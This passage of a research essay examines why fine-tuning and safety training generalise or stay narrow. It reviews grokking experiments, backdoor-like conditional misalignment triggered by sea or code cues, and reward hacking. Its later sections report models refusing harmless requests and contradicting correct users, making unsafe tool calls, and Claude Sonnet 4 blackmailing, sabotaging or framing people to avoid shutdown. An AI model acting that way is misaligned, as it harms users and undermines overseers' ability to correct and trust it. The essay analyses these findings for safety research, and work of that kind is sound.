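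Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that calling a solution simple doesn't explain why it should generalise. Classical theorems guarantee good generalisation when the whole class of functions a learner can choose from is limited. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of one chosen function. Compression bounds do apply to individual models, but they are tight only if models that fit the data happen to compress well under the chosen code, which is an assumption about the data.

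A function's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it. The function sin(αx) looks very simple if we count parameters, because it has only one, α. Yet there are arbitrarily large sets of points on which it can reproduce any pattern of yes-or-no labels, given the right value of α.

I think the objection leaves the bounds intact but limits their use in prediction.

If a trained model fits its data and compresses well, the guarantee of generalisation holds regardless of why it compresses, but nobody can predict from the model's size that it will compress. In fine-tuning, the compressed description is written in terms of the pretrained model.

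### Separate clocks for memorising and generalising

Even if training eventually arrives at the general solution, it may reach the memorised one first. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how quickly small networks reach each solution. The networks were two-layer transformers trained on division modulo a prime p. Modulo 7, for example, 5 divided by 2 is 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The researchers trained each network on half of the p(p − 1) possible problems and tested it on the other half.

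Song and Ye define the complexity of a dataset as the number of bits needed to store its answers if they were random:

K = n · log₂(p + 2)

Here n is the number of training problems, and the 2 accounts for the division and equals signs in the vocabulary. For p = 113, the list of answers to the 6,328 training problems is about 43,300 bits long, at 6.85 bits per answer.

They then measured capacity by training networks on random data, as Morris and colleagues had done, and found 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the earlier figure, so capacity per parameter evidently varies. They trained with strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and this may explain some of the difference.

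At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to store the answers for p = 113. If spare capacity caused memorising, networks above roughly that size should memorise first. They behaved differently. As the networks grew, Song and Ye saw three regimes:

- The smallest networks learned neither the training answers nor the rule in the time available.
- Somewhat larger ones generalised at once, with no delay between mastering the training problems and the test problems.
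- Beyond a further size, networks consistently memorised first and generalised later, which is grokking.

The middle regime included networks with more capacity than they needed to store the training answers. For p = 107, at least one of ten runs with about 137,000 parameters generalised without delay, although a network of that size had 2.8 times the capacity needed. For several primes, the first networks to succeed on both halves of the data were slightly too small to store the training answers, so they must have learned something more compact than a list of those answers.

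To explain the regimes, Song and Ye measured memorisation and generalisation separately. They counted the epochs, or full passes through the data, that a network takes to memorise a random dataset of the same complexity, and the epochs it takes to answer 99% of the unseen division problems correctly. Small networks generalise in fewer epochs than they memorise. Both processes speed up as networks grow, but memorisation speeds up more and eventually becomes the faster of the two. Across ten primes, the network size at which this happens closely predicted the order of the sizes at which consistent grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988, but the sizes themselves were typically about 32% smaller than predicted.

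The fitted curves also implied that no size of network would grok consistently for primes above about 168. Five exceptions occurred at primes just above that limit, but none at 193, 197 or 199. So with enough data, even the larger networks in the experiment did not reliably memorise first.

Memorising time depended mainly on f, the dataset's complexity as a share of the network's capacity. For values of f from 0.018 to 0.513, the fit was

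memorising time ≈ 12.07 · exp(11.11 · f) epochs

This gives 12.07 × 1.25, or about 15 epochs, when the data would fill 2% of capacity, and 12.07 × 258, or about 3,100, when they would fill half. Larger networks therefore memorise the same dataset in far fewer epochs. This supports part of the patch view, because a huge model fine-tuned on a tiny dataset can memorise it with almost no slowdown.

This formula can't be meaningfully applied to a safety dataset, because a pretrained model with billions of parameters has already learned most of the language in the examples. At 2 bits per token and the lower capacity figure, the 3-million-token set has an f of about 0.001 on an 8-billion-parameter model, far below the range of the fit. The formula would give about 12 epochs, while a second fit by Song and Ye, over a selected range of f and with constants of 2.94 and 15.5, would give about 3. The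 timings also depend on the training settings and on leaving out about a quarter of the random-data runs, which did not finish memorising within the limit.

They measured training accuracy with dropout on, which lowers it, and test accuracy with dropout off. Scoring the random-data runs without dropout made memorising look two to fourteen times faster. Some of the networks that seemed to generalise immediately may therefore have memorised slightly earlier than the scores indicate.

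Networks that memorised the training problems first almost always generalised later. In 13,407 of the 17,360 runs in the map of network sizes and primes, the network mastered the training problems first and the unseen ones later. In 3,583 there was no delay, and only one run ended with the training problems mastered and the unseen ones not. But every network trained on half of all possible problems, with strong weight decay. Varma and colleagues got lasting memorisation by cutting the data below the critical dataset size. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that too few examples can make memorisation last, while spare capacity mostly affects how soon a network memorises.

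### Variety instead of volume

The number of examples may still be the wrong thing to count. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) kept the amount of training data fixed and changed how many different tasks it contained. Each task had a hidden list of eight numbers, w. A prompt gave the network up to 16 inputs x, each with a target equal to w · x plus noise, and the network had to predict each target from the examples before it.

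A network can do this in two ways. It can store the hidden lists from training, check which ones fit the examples in the prompt, and average them, weighted by how well they fit. This is the best possible method on the training tasks but works poorly on new ones. Alternatively, it can use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates w from the examples and works for any task of this kind.

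With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved as if it had stored them. With more tasks, it moved towards the general method. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more examples of each task made the network rely more on the stored tasks. Above it, more examples of each task brought the network closer to ridge regression and improved its performance on new tasks. The network generalised even though relying on the stored tasks would have given a lower training error.

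Adding layers or widening the network raised the threshold, and weight decay lowered it. A smaller network, with half as many layers and half the width, had a threshold of about 2,900 tasks. Given these dimensions, the larger network had roughly eight times as many weights, and its threshold was between 6 and 11 times higher. Two networks are far too few to establish a law, but the results are consistent with a threshold that depends on the number of different tasks per parameter. This is the best support in these experiments for a ratio like the one in the patch argument, but with the number of different tasks in place of the number of tokens.

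It isn't clear whether the larger network switched because it was running out of capacity. Storing 32,768 hidden lists at 8 bits per number takes about 2.1 million bits. That is a little over a third of the network's capacity if it stores 3.6 bits per parameter, but more than its full capacity if it stores 0.785.

If safety training works similarly, a model would generalise less well from 10,000 requests for the same kind of dangerous help than from a smaller number spread over many kinds of situation. Adding more examples of one kind could even strengthen a solution that works only for that kind. It is much harder to say what counts as a separate task for ethical decisions than for lists of numbers, where it is obvious.

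### What carries over to fine-tuning

The result most likely to apply elsewhere is that spare capacity doesn't determine what a network learns. It held for image networks and small transformers trained on very different data. Larger networks probably memorise faster in other settings too, though probably not at the same rates. Fine-tuning runs are much shorter than the runs in these experiments, so they can produce a general solution only if it is quick to learn. Experiments on networks that start from random weights don't test whether pretraining makes it quick to learn.

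In the image and division experiments, generalising meant doing well on new examples from the same source as the training data. The compression bound also assumes that new examples come from that source. In the earlier example of 10,000 safety prompts, the bound at 95% confidence allows the full 10,000-bit list of decisions an error on new prompts up to 59 points above its training error, which is useless for a yes-or-no decision. It allows 11 points for the 370-bit general rule and only 4 for the 50-bit cue that never fails in training. The cue therefore has the strongest guarantee, but only if every new prompt comes from the same kind of chat.

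## When trained behaviour depends on cues from the training data

People use fine-tuned models for many things that the training examples never covered, and a cue that worked perfectly in training can fail in those uses. On the patch view, trained behaviour should stay close to the situations in the examples, whereas if fine-tuning selects a character, the behaviour should appear almost everywhere. Neither view predicts the results of several recent experiments, in which models behaved badly on many subjects, but mainly when the prompt resembled the training data in some particular way.

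### Poisonous fish recipes

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets of recipes. The fish and seafood recipes, which made up 10%, 20% or 30% of a set, all included something poisonous or dangerous. The other recipes were safe.

They then asked the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used to detect emergent misalignment, none of them a request for a recipe, and a second version of each that mentioned fish or the sea. After training on 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 1.4% when asked to choose historical guests for a seafood dinner party, and 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The rate was 0% on the plain versions of these three questions.

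A strict patch would have affected only fish recipes, while a change of character would also have affected answers to the plain questions. But the rates are low, and with 100 answers sampled per question, each may come from a handful of bad answers. Dubiński and colleagues also picked these three questions out of the eight. The split between plain and sea-themed questions was less clean in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. The main text gives zero rates for plain questions, but an appendix shows GPT-4.1 misbehaving on several of them with only 10% poisonous recipes. On average, both models still did worse on the sea-themed versions at every proportion of poisonous recipes.

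### Insecure code and a code-like format

A second experiment produced much higher rates. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mix of Betley and colleagues' insecure code and ordinary chats with helpful, harmless answers. They tested the models on the eight plain questions, with and without a system prompt. The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

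When 20% of the training mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the code-like format, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without the format, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone had given misaligned answers to the same questions about a fifth of the time, so making a tenth of the data ordinary chat was apparently enough to hide nearly all of the misalignment from the standard test.

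The proportion of insecure code had less effect than one might expect. As it increased from 20% to 90%, GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour under the code-like format rose by less than three points, to 25.0%, and GPT-4.1's rose to 43.3%. On some questions, misbehaviour peaked at an intermediate proportion and then declined. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training six times at three of the proportions, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance.

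The cue was also fairly general. A web-programming template raised the rate, and so did a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, even though the note didn't change the format of the answer. The models seem to have responded to the idea of code more than to any exact string. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, showed the same pattern. After training on bad security advice instead, a request for an explanation suited to a beginner was enough to bring out the misbehaviour.

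### Later training on good examples

A developer who finds such a problem might train the model further on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary chats. After 10,000 chats, the misalignment rate was at most 0.1% on the plain questions and 0.41% under the code-like format. The original GPT-4o's rate under that format was 0%.

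The paper correctly describes this as conditional misalignment that survives later training, but very little of it survived. Only about ten of 2,400 answers (0.41%) were misaligned, across three training runs with 800 answers each. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also kept some misbehaviour under the code-like format, as did models trained on a different collection of good examples.

Good example chats were much less effective when mixed with the insecure code than when they came after it. A likely reason is that, with a mixture, the model trains on insecure code until the end, which maintains the bad behaviour on prompts that look like code. When the chats come last, the model is no longer training on insecure code, and even chats that don't look like code can gradually remove the behaviour.

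### Bad examples with an excuse

Broad misalignment can also appear in models from the control experiment, where users wanted insecure code for a computer security class and this reason had seemed to prevent it. Dubiński and colleagues tested models trained on the same data, but wrapped each question in a note about preparing class materials. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, although the note also said that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

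Some developers use inoculation prompting, in which they add an instruction to the training examples that requests or permits the bad behaviour, then leave the instruction out when the model is deployed. They hope the model will learn to associate the behaviour with the instruction and behave normally without it.

Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation on a dataset of 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when a prompt used that format. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models did so nearly every time the instruction was present and almost never without it. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the persona at substantial rates, so a cue can evidently work through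 shared words even when the meaning is the opposite. With a different inoculation instruction, however, only close paraphrases had this effect, which makes it hard to predict which other instructions will act as cues.

### A search for misplaced behaviour

These experiments used deliberately bad data, so they do not show whether ordinary post-training creates similar cues. Murray and colleagues looked for them in commercial assistants with a search tool called SURF. It starts from a written description of a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a long list of features that prompts can have, such as "the query is in Russian". The search then repeats four steps:

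1. It picks up to five features, and a language model writes prompts that have all of them.
2. The assistant under test answers the prompts.
3. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault.
4. The tool keeps the worst cases and picks their features more often in the next round.

A round typically tries 360 prompts, and several searches run in parallel because each tends to settle on different kinds of prompt. Murray and colleagues collected 75 final outputs for each combination of model and fault. The table shows the percentage that had the fault.

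| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Contradicting a correct user | Analysis that ignores the user's needs | Needless code | Needless maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
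| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These percentages come from a search for failures, so they do not measure how often the faults occur in ordinary use. A value of 100 means that all 75 outputs had the fault after the search had concentrated on prompts likely to cause it. A model with that score may still answer most harmless requests, and a low value may only mean that the search did badly.

The faults were also repeatable. Murray and colleagues reworded each of the worst prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to every version. For most faults, the average failure rate was in the tens of percent, and the rewording lowered it only slightly.

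When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model had the right sum, so the fault lay in when it contradicts people. With another sum, it wrongly said no in all 20 attempts at "Is 2+5=7?" and all 20 at "Is it correct that 2+5=7?". It never did so for "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or when the numbers were spelled out as words. Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in the wording. The cue doesn't match any obvious concept, and they could not trace it because Anthropic's training data is not public.

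### Tracing cues to particular examples

They could do this for Tülu 3 because its training data is public. Given a bad answer, their second tool, TURF, finds the 1,000 training answers most similar to it in the relevant respect and counts the features that their prompts share. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unwanted code when a question used formal language. The formal word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

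A shared feature does not prove a cause, so Murray and colleagues also trained models on altered data. Their main example is CoCoNot, a safety dataset meant to make the model less willing to accept false assumptions. About 250 of its prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the answers correct the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to reject the premise of such questions even when it was true, for instance denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

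The researchers varied the number of false-invention questions in the training data and added different numbers of true ones with proper answers. Removing false questions or adding true ones made models less likely to reject true inventions, and models still rejected false inventions more than 90% of the time. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot also lowered the rate of wrong rejections, so different parts of the data together caused the fault.

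The answers to those 250 questions make up less than 0.03% of Tülu 3's example answers. On their own, they fit the rule "correct false claims about inventions" and the rule "deny any claim put in this form" equally well. Distinguishing the two rules requires examples in which the claim is true. Adding more false claims would have made the dataset larger without providing evidence against the wrong rule.

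In a separate test, Murray and colleagues compared Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same example answers, so the largest had about a fiftieth as many fine-tuning tokens per parameter as the smallest. They tested three cues, such as a question being in Malay, which led the models to give short answers. The smallest model was the most consistently affected, but all three had learned the cues, and there was no obvious trend with size. If spare capacity were the main cause of narrow behaviour, the largest model should have depended on cues the most.

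Reinforcement learning strengthened some cues and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. Text placed before the question had a more consistent effect. Any earlier exchange made Tülu 3 less likely to reject a true invention, and even after ten examples of rejection, it did so less often than with no earlier text. Part of the cue seems to have been that the question came first. If refusals learned from short chats also depend on such a cue, they could weaken in a long task even when the dangerous request stays the same.

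### Good behaviour in chat and bad behaviour with tools

The closest case to real safety training comes from Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking in production training environments. In reward hacking, a model gets its reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. According to Dubiński and colleagues, models that learned to do this also became misaligned more broadly. After safety training on chat-like prompts, the models showed no misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which they carried out tasks with tools.

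Both the bad behaviour and the safety training were realistic here, and nobody had planted a cue in either. But the 70% is the highest figure from several tests, and it is a share of the earlier misalignment, not of all answers.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also report that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that it might leave fewer cues in reinforcement learning than in their own experiments, because the model trains on answers it wrote itself under the inoculation instruction, often with written reasoning. When they trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had written itself, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned under that instruction, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Including reasoning also lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1. They did not test full reinforcement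 learning.

Refusals show a similar gap between chat and tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models the same harmful requests in plain chat and in a setting with tools for finance, healthcare, education or law. They defined 20 forbidden actions, such as changing a record without authorisation, so that a program could check each tool call. In chat, the models refused between 44% and 76% of the requests. With tools, each model made unsafe calls for between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat.

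The lowest figure makes Command R 7B look safer than it was. The model used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. The prompts in the tool setting also named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the format. Still, a safety reminder in the system prompt cut the rate from 37% to 11% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B. The reminder adds no information about the request itself, so these two models could probably recognise the danger in many cases where they had acted anyway. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports cases where leading models refused in words while making the forbidden call in the same run.

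Cues from training may not fully explain why models refuse less when they use tools. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, attributes part of the loss to tool results accumulating during the task, which makes the original request less prominent and leads the model to concentrate on reporting what it has found. Repeating the request and image just before the final answer restored some of the refusals. A model that had learned a general rule could also fail to refuse if it lost track of the request, so a fair test for cues should keep the request prominent.

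### What a condition costs

None of these studies counts bits, but an explanation based on description length fits most of their results. This explanation is an inference that goes further than the researchers' own conclusions.

A condition such as "only when the prompt is about fish" takes just 37 bits to specify, using the earlier estimate for a cue with a single feature, provided that the model already represents the idea. Suppose that a fifth of the training examples are bad and the model can't distinguish them by their prompts. It then does best by giving a bad answer a probability of 20% every time, which leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty per example. A condition that separates good from bad examples perfectly removes this uncertainty, so after about 50 examples it saves more bits than it takes to specify.

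If all the examples are bad, there is no uncertainty for the condition to remove, so its 37 bits are wasted. If 90% are bad, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits per example, and the condition saves more bits than it uses after about 80 examples. This matches the finding that training on insecure code alone produced broad misalignment, while training on data that was one-tenth ordinary chat produced conditional misalignment. Model size hardly matters, because having a thousand times as many features to choose from would add only ten bits to the condition.

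The condition limits when the bad behaviour appears, but not what the behaviour is. The model learns from safe recipes for other dishes how to act when there is no fish, but the data contains no good advice about a fishing trip. Soligo and colleagues found that confining bad behaviour to one field takes a larger change to the weights than letting it spread. The smallest weight change that fits the data may therefore produce a broad disposition that is active only under a narrow condition. If so, the patch view is right about when the behaviour appears, and the selection view is right about what kind of behaviour it is.

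Behaviour that is good in one setting should also spread to settings where it is wrong when nothing in the training data limits it. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports this for several models fine-tuned only on examples that were appropriate in their own setting. In a different setting, where the same behaviour was wrong, the rate of misaligned answers about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

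For reward hacking, it is easy to see why training would favour good behaviour that depends on context. One stage of training rewarded cheating on tasks and another rewarded good behaviour in chat, so a model that behaved well only in chat could do well in both. The reason is less clear for ordinary refusals. Harmless tool-using tasks don't conflict with the rule "refuse dangerous requests", so a model that had learned this rule exactly would gain nothing by limiting it to chat. But a model that refuses too readily would lose reward on those tasks, and refusing only in chat would be a simple way to avoid that loss. Crude refusals might therefore be more likely than precise ones to depend on cues such as the chat format.

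If so, refusals learned without any competing tool-using data should carry over to tools more easily. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small pilot in which models learned from 80 plain-text refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, with no tool calls. In three cases, the models then made fewer harmful tool calls and kept making harmless ones. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer of both, and other runs were inconclusive. The pilot is weak support at best, because it had only one training run per model and all the models had already been through their developers' own post-training.

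The explanation also doesn't fully account for GPT-4o's behaviour after fine-tuning on insecure code alone. Its misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when prompts resembled code, although the fine-tuning set contained no good examples that would have made it useful to learn when to misbehave. Li and colleagues' finding that misbehaviour weakens with distance from the training data fits this result better. It suggests that some dependence on cues arises simply because similar prompts produce similar activity inside the model.

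### Examples that make a cue unreliable

If contrasting examples make behaviour depend on a cue, examples that combine the cue with good behaviour should remove that dependence. *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 pieces of bad advice about computer security, law or medicine. Afterwards, 34–38% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Adding 1,080 harmless requests with good answers cut this to 1.9–5.6%. But the rate rose to 18.9–58.2% when a sentence before the question mentioned a situation from the same field as the bad advice, such as changing passwords at work.

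They then replaced half of the 1,080 good examples with copies of the other half. Each copy kept its good answer but had a sentence from one of the bad-advice prompts added before or after the request. For example, a request for a harmless fact might follow a remark about a security alert. In two comparison sets of the same size, the copies had no added sentence in one set and a sentence from an everyday chat in the other. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers when the test question came with a cue.

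| Good examples added to the bad advice | Security | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 different examples | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Half of them, each used twice | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| Copies with a sentence from an everyday chat | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| Copies with a sentence from the bad-advice prompts | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

Every row had the same amount of good data, so the improvement must come from the added sentences. The model still gave bad advice more than 92% of the time when asked for advice in the field it had trained on. The copies had removed most of the broad misbehaviour that appeared with the cue but did not affect the narrow task, as the description-length account would predict.

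Mai and Kaczér argue that the model had learned a false association between the field and bad answers, and that good examples can break it only if they mention the field. Their own comparison with everyday sentences doesn't quite support this, because those sentences had nothing to do with security, law or medicine, yet produced about three-quarters of the improvement. They may have taught the model to answer the request and pay less attention to any accompanying remark. Many of the remaining bad answers did respond to the remark, with bad advice on whatever the user had mentioned in passing.

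Mai and Kaczér also repeated the fish experiment on the same model, with 20% poisonous recipes. The model gave misaligned answers 5.4% of the time without a cue, 17.8% with a cue about the sea, and 25.3% with a sentence about cooking, even though four-fifths of the recipes in the training set were safe. Fish perfectly separated the bad examples from the good ones, but the cooking cue had a larger effect, so the model had not simply learned the condition that best fit the data. The mixtures of insecure code and chat had almost no effect on this model, with at most 2.5% misaligned answers whether or not the prompt looked like code. A given model may therefore not learn a simple condition even when it fits the data.

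## Whether the amount of safety data or its content decides how far it generalises

Mai and Kaczér changed how far good behaviour spread by adding a sentence to some of their training examples, without changing the number of examples. But they had misaligned their model on purpose. Kutasov and colleagues made a similar comparison in real safety training at Anthropic, testing how well datasets of different sizes and contents corrected a single fault in Claude. If the ratio of data to parameters decides how far safety training generalises, the largest of these datasets should have worked best.

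### One fault and several datasets

Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes took harmful actions in fictional scenarios to achieve a goal or avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues reported that it did so in an average of 22% of runs across three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained the model on scenarios much like the tests. Claude generated the scenarios and the answers, and an automatic judge removed every transcript in which the assistant did the unethical thing. For a second version of the data, Claude wrote its answers under an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and be open about its uncertainty, which the researchers deleted before training. These answers contained more reasoning about ethics, whereas in the first version the assistant had often just ignored the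 chance to misbehave.

The last dataset, chats in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas, was much less like the tests. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why that decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

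| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned runs |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, filtered for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with better-reasoned answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The two datasets each have about 30 million tokens and cover the same kind of scenario, but training on one left five times as much misbehaviour as training on the other. The advice set worked as well as a set 28 times its size.

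The model trained on advice also did better on a broader test, an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. It had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of scenarios. Anthropic saw something similar in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the artificial scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations far from those scenarios, though, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This comparison is weaker because the two models also differ in other ways. Still, the larger dataset seems to have produced something closer to a patch and the smaller one something closer to a general rule, which is the reverse of what one would expect from the ratio.

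Anthropic made the data, trained the models and ran its own tests, so the results need independent confirmation. Kutasov and colleagues also tried many datasets, and the best of many will usually look a little better than it is. The fall from 22% to 1% is too large to be explained by that selection, but the factor of 28 could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

Outsiders can no longer learn much from running the published scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran two of them 48 times on four recent models and saw no harmful actions. It attributes this to developers' training having caught up with the public scenarios, and calls for harder, less public ones. The experiments on Sonnet 4 don't have this problem, because Anthropic finished pretraining that model before publishing the scenarios.

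### How much a filtered transcript adds

It may seem strange that 30 million tokens of good behaviour made so little difference. An estimate in bits makes it less strange. Suppose that Sonnet 4 wrote the transcripts itself and behaved well in 78% of them, as it did in the tests. Throwing away the other 22% changes what the model would have written by only

log₂(1 / 0.78) ≈ 0.36 bits per transcript

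however long the transcripts are. Ten thousand of them carry about 3,600 bits, or roughly 0.0001 bits per token. Nearly everything else in the dataset is text the model was already likely to produce. Answers written under an extra instruction differ more from what the model would write without one, so they can carry more information in the same number of tokens.

In one of the filtered transcripts, the assistant runs a boat repair service and has an opportunity to sabotage a competing AI. The assistant analyses propeller damage and the competitor's safety record at length, but addresses the sabotage in only a sentence or two. A model could imitate nearly all of that answer without learning why sabotage is wrong.

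The advice dataset's effect also depended heavily on how Anthropic produced the answers. Claude drafted each answer under an instruction that included part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Another copy of Claude then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant section better. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below the 22% they had started from. Leaving out the step that made the users' questions more realistic raised the rate only to 2%, a change within the margin of error.

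They conclude that the reasons in an answer matter more than the action it shows. The rewriting result fits this only loosely, because the unrewritten drafts also came from a model that had the constitution in its context, and a similar extra instruction had been enough to make the artificial scenarios work. Something in the rewritten answers made a 19-fold difference, but so far it has only been labelled "quality", not explained.

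### Falling back on pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude 4's misbehaviour mainly to gaps in its safety data. They think that in situations the data didn't cover, the model fell back on patterns of AI behaviour it had learned in pretraining. For example, a scenario in which an engineer is having a secret affair and an AI is about to be shut down resembles the start of a thriller, and AIs in thrillers often behave badly. This explanation differs from elasticity because safety training had never changed the behaviour.

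Some support for this comes from a test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. It seems to have learned part of its good conduct as a fact about a character called Claude, so the name acts as a cue. But it still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, so the name explains only some of the problem.

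If the diagnosis is right, changing the model's expectations about AI should help even if the new text doesn't mention the tests. The researchers took a pretrained model with no post-training and trained it on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that follow the constitution, then on a small set of general chats. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained only on the chats, although the stories were not about blackmail. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

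This method, synthetic document training, uses generated texts that resemble the blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts a model reads in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues also turned the documents into chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude replies with the same information. The documents taught the constitution's contents better than the chats did. They guess that a model learns facts mostly from documents, and that it might learn from such chats that the assistant tends to make things up about itself.

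The volume of documents clearly mattered. The blackmail rate kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens, and one mixture of more than 300 million tokens reduced it from over 60% to 25%. The smaller collections were not random samples of the larger ones, so some of the improvement may come from differences in content.

Training on 3 million tokens of advice left 1% misalignment and training on 300 million tokens of documents left 25%, but this doesn't show that the advice was better data, because the two were used on different models. The advice was given to a finished assistant with all of its earlier safety training, while the documents were given to a pretrained model that was afterwards trained on only a small amount of general chat. The advice may have worked so well because it drew on values the assistant had already learned.

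The documents did not fully connect the constitution to the model's own character. The models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked "what do you think", and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Later reinforcement learning and unused tools

Developers usually follow such training with reinforcement learning, which could remove its effects. Kutasov and colleagues trained three of four versions of a small Claude model on documents about the constitution, then gave all four reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Those three kept their advantage over the fourth, and their behaviour continued to improve.

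This is a fairly easy test of durability, because the later training rewarded the same kind of behaviour that the earlier training taught. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

In another experiment, they kept the harmful requests the same but changed their surroundings. In the ordinary harmlessness environments, a user made a harmful request in chat, with little or no system prompt. The new versions added tool definitions and more varied system prompts. The model never needed the tools and always had a human user to talk to, but adding these environments to the training mixture still made performance on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests improve faster.

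The researchers describe this reduction in misalignment as substantial in the introduction to their post and as small but significant in the results section. They also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement. But a model that sees refusals both with and without tools is less likely to learn plain chat as the cue for refusing, and the new environments added this variety without adding any new requests.

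### The same examples with different background reading

The documents a model was trained on earlier can also change what it learns from a fixed set of examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trained a model on synthetic documents about the rules and values it is supposed to have.

One experiment demonstrated the effect with fine-tuning chats that expressed preferences about cheese. The preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, could reflect a liking for either affordable things or American things. Before fine-tuning, one copy of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by a fondness for America. Both copies were then trained on the same chats. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper options in art, transport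 and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

More cheese preferences could not have taught the model which of the two values was right, because every preference fitted both. The documents determined which value it learned, but the cheese chats also contributed, since models trained on the documents and then given general training without the chats showed the values less strongly.

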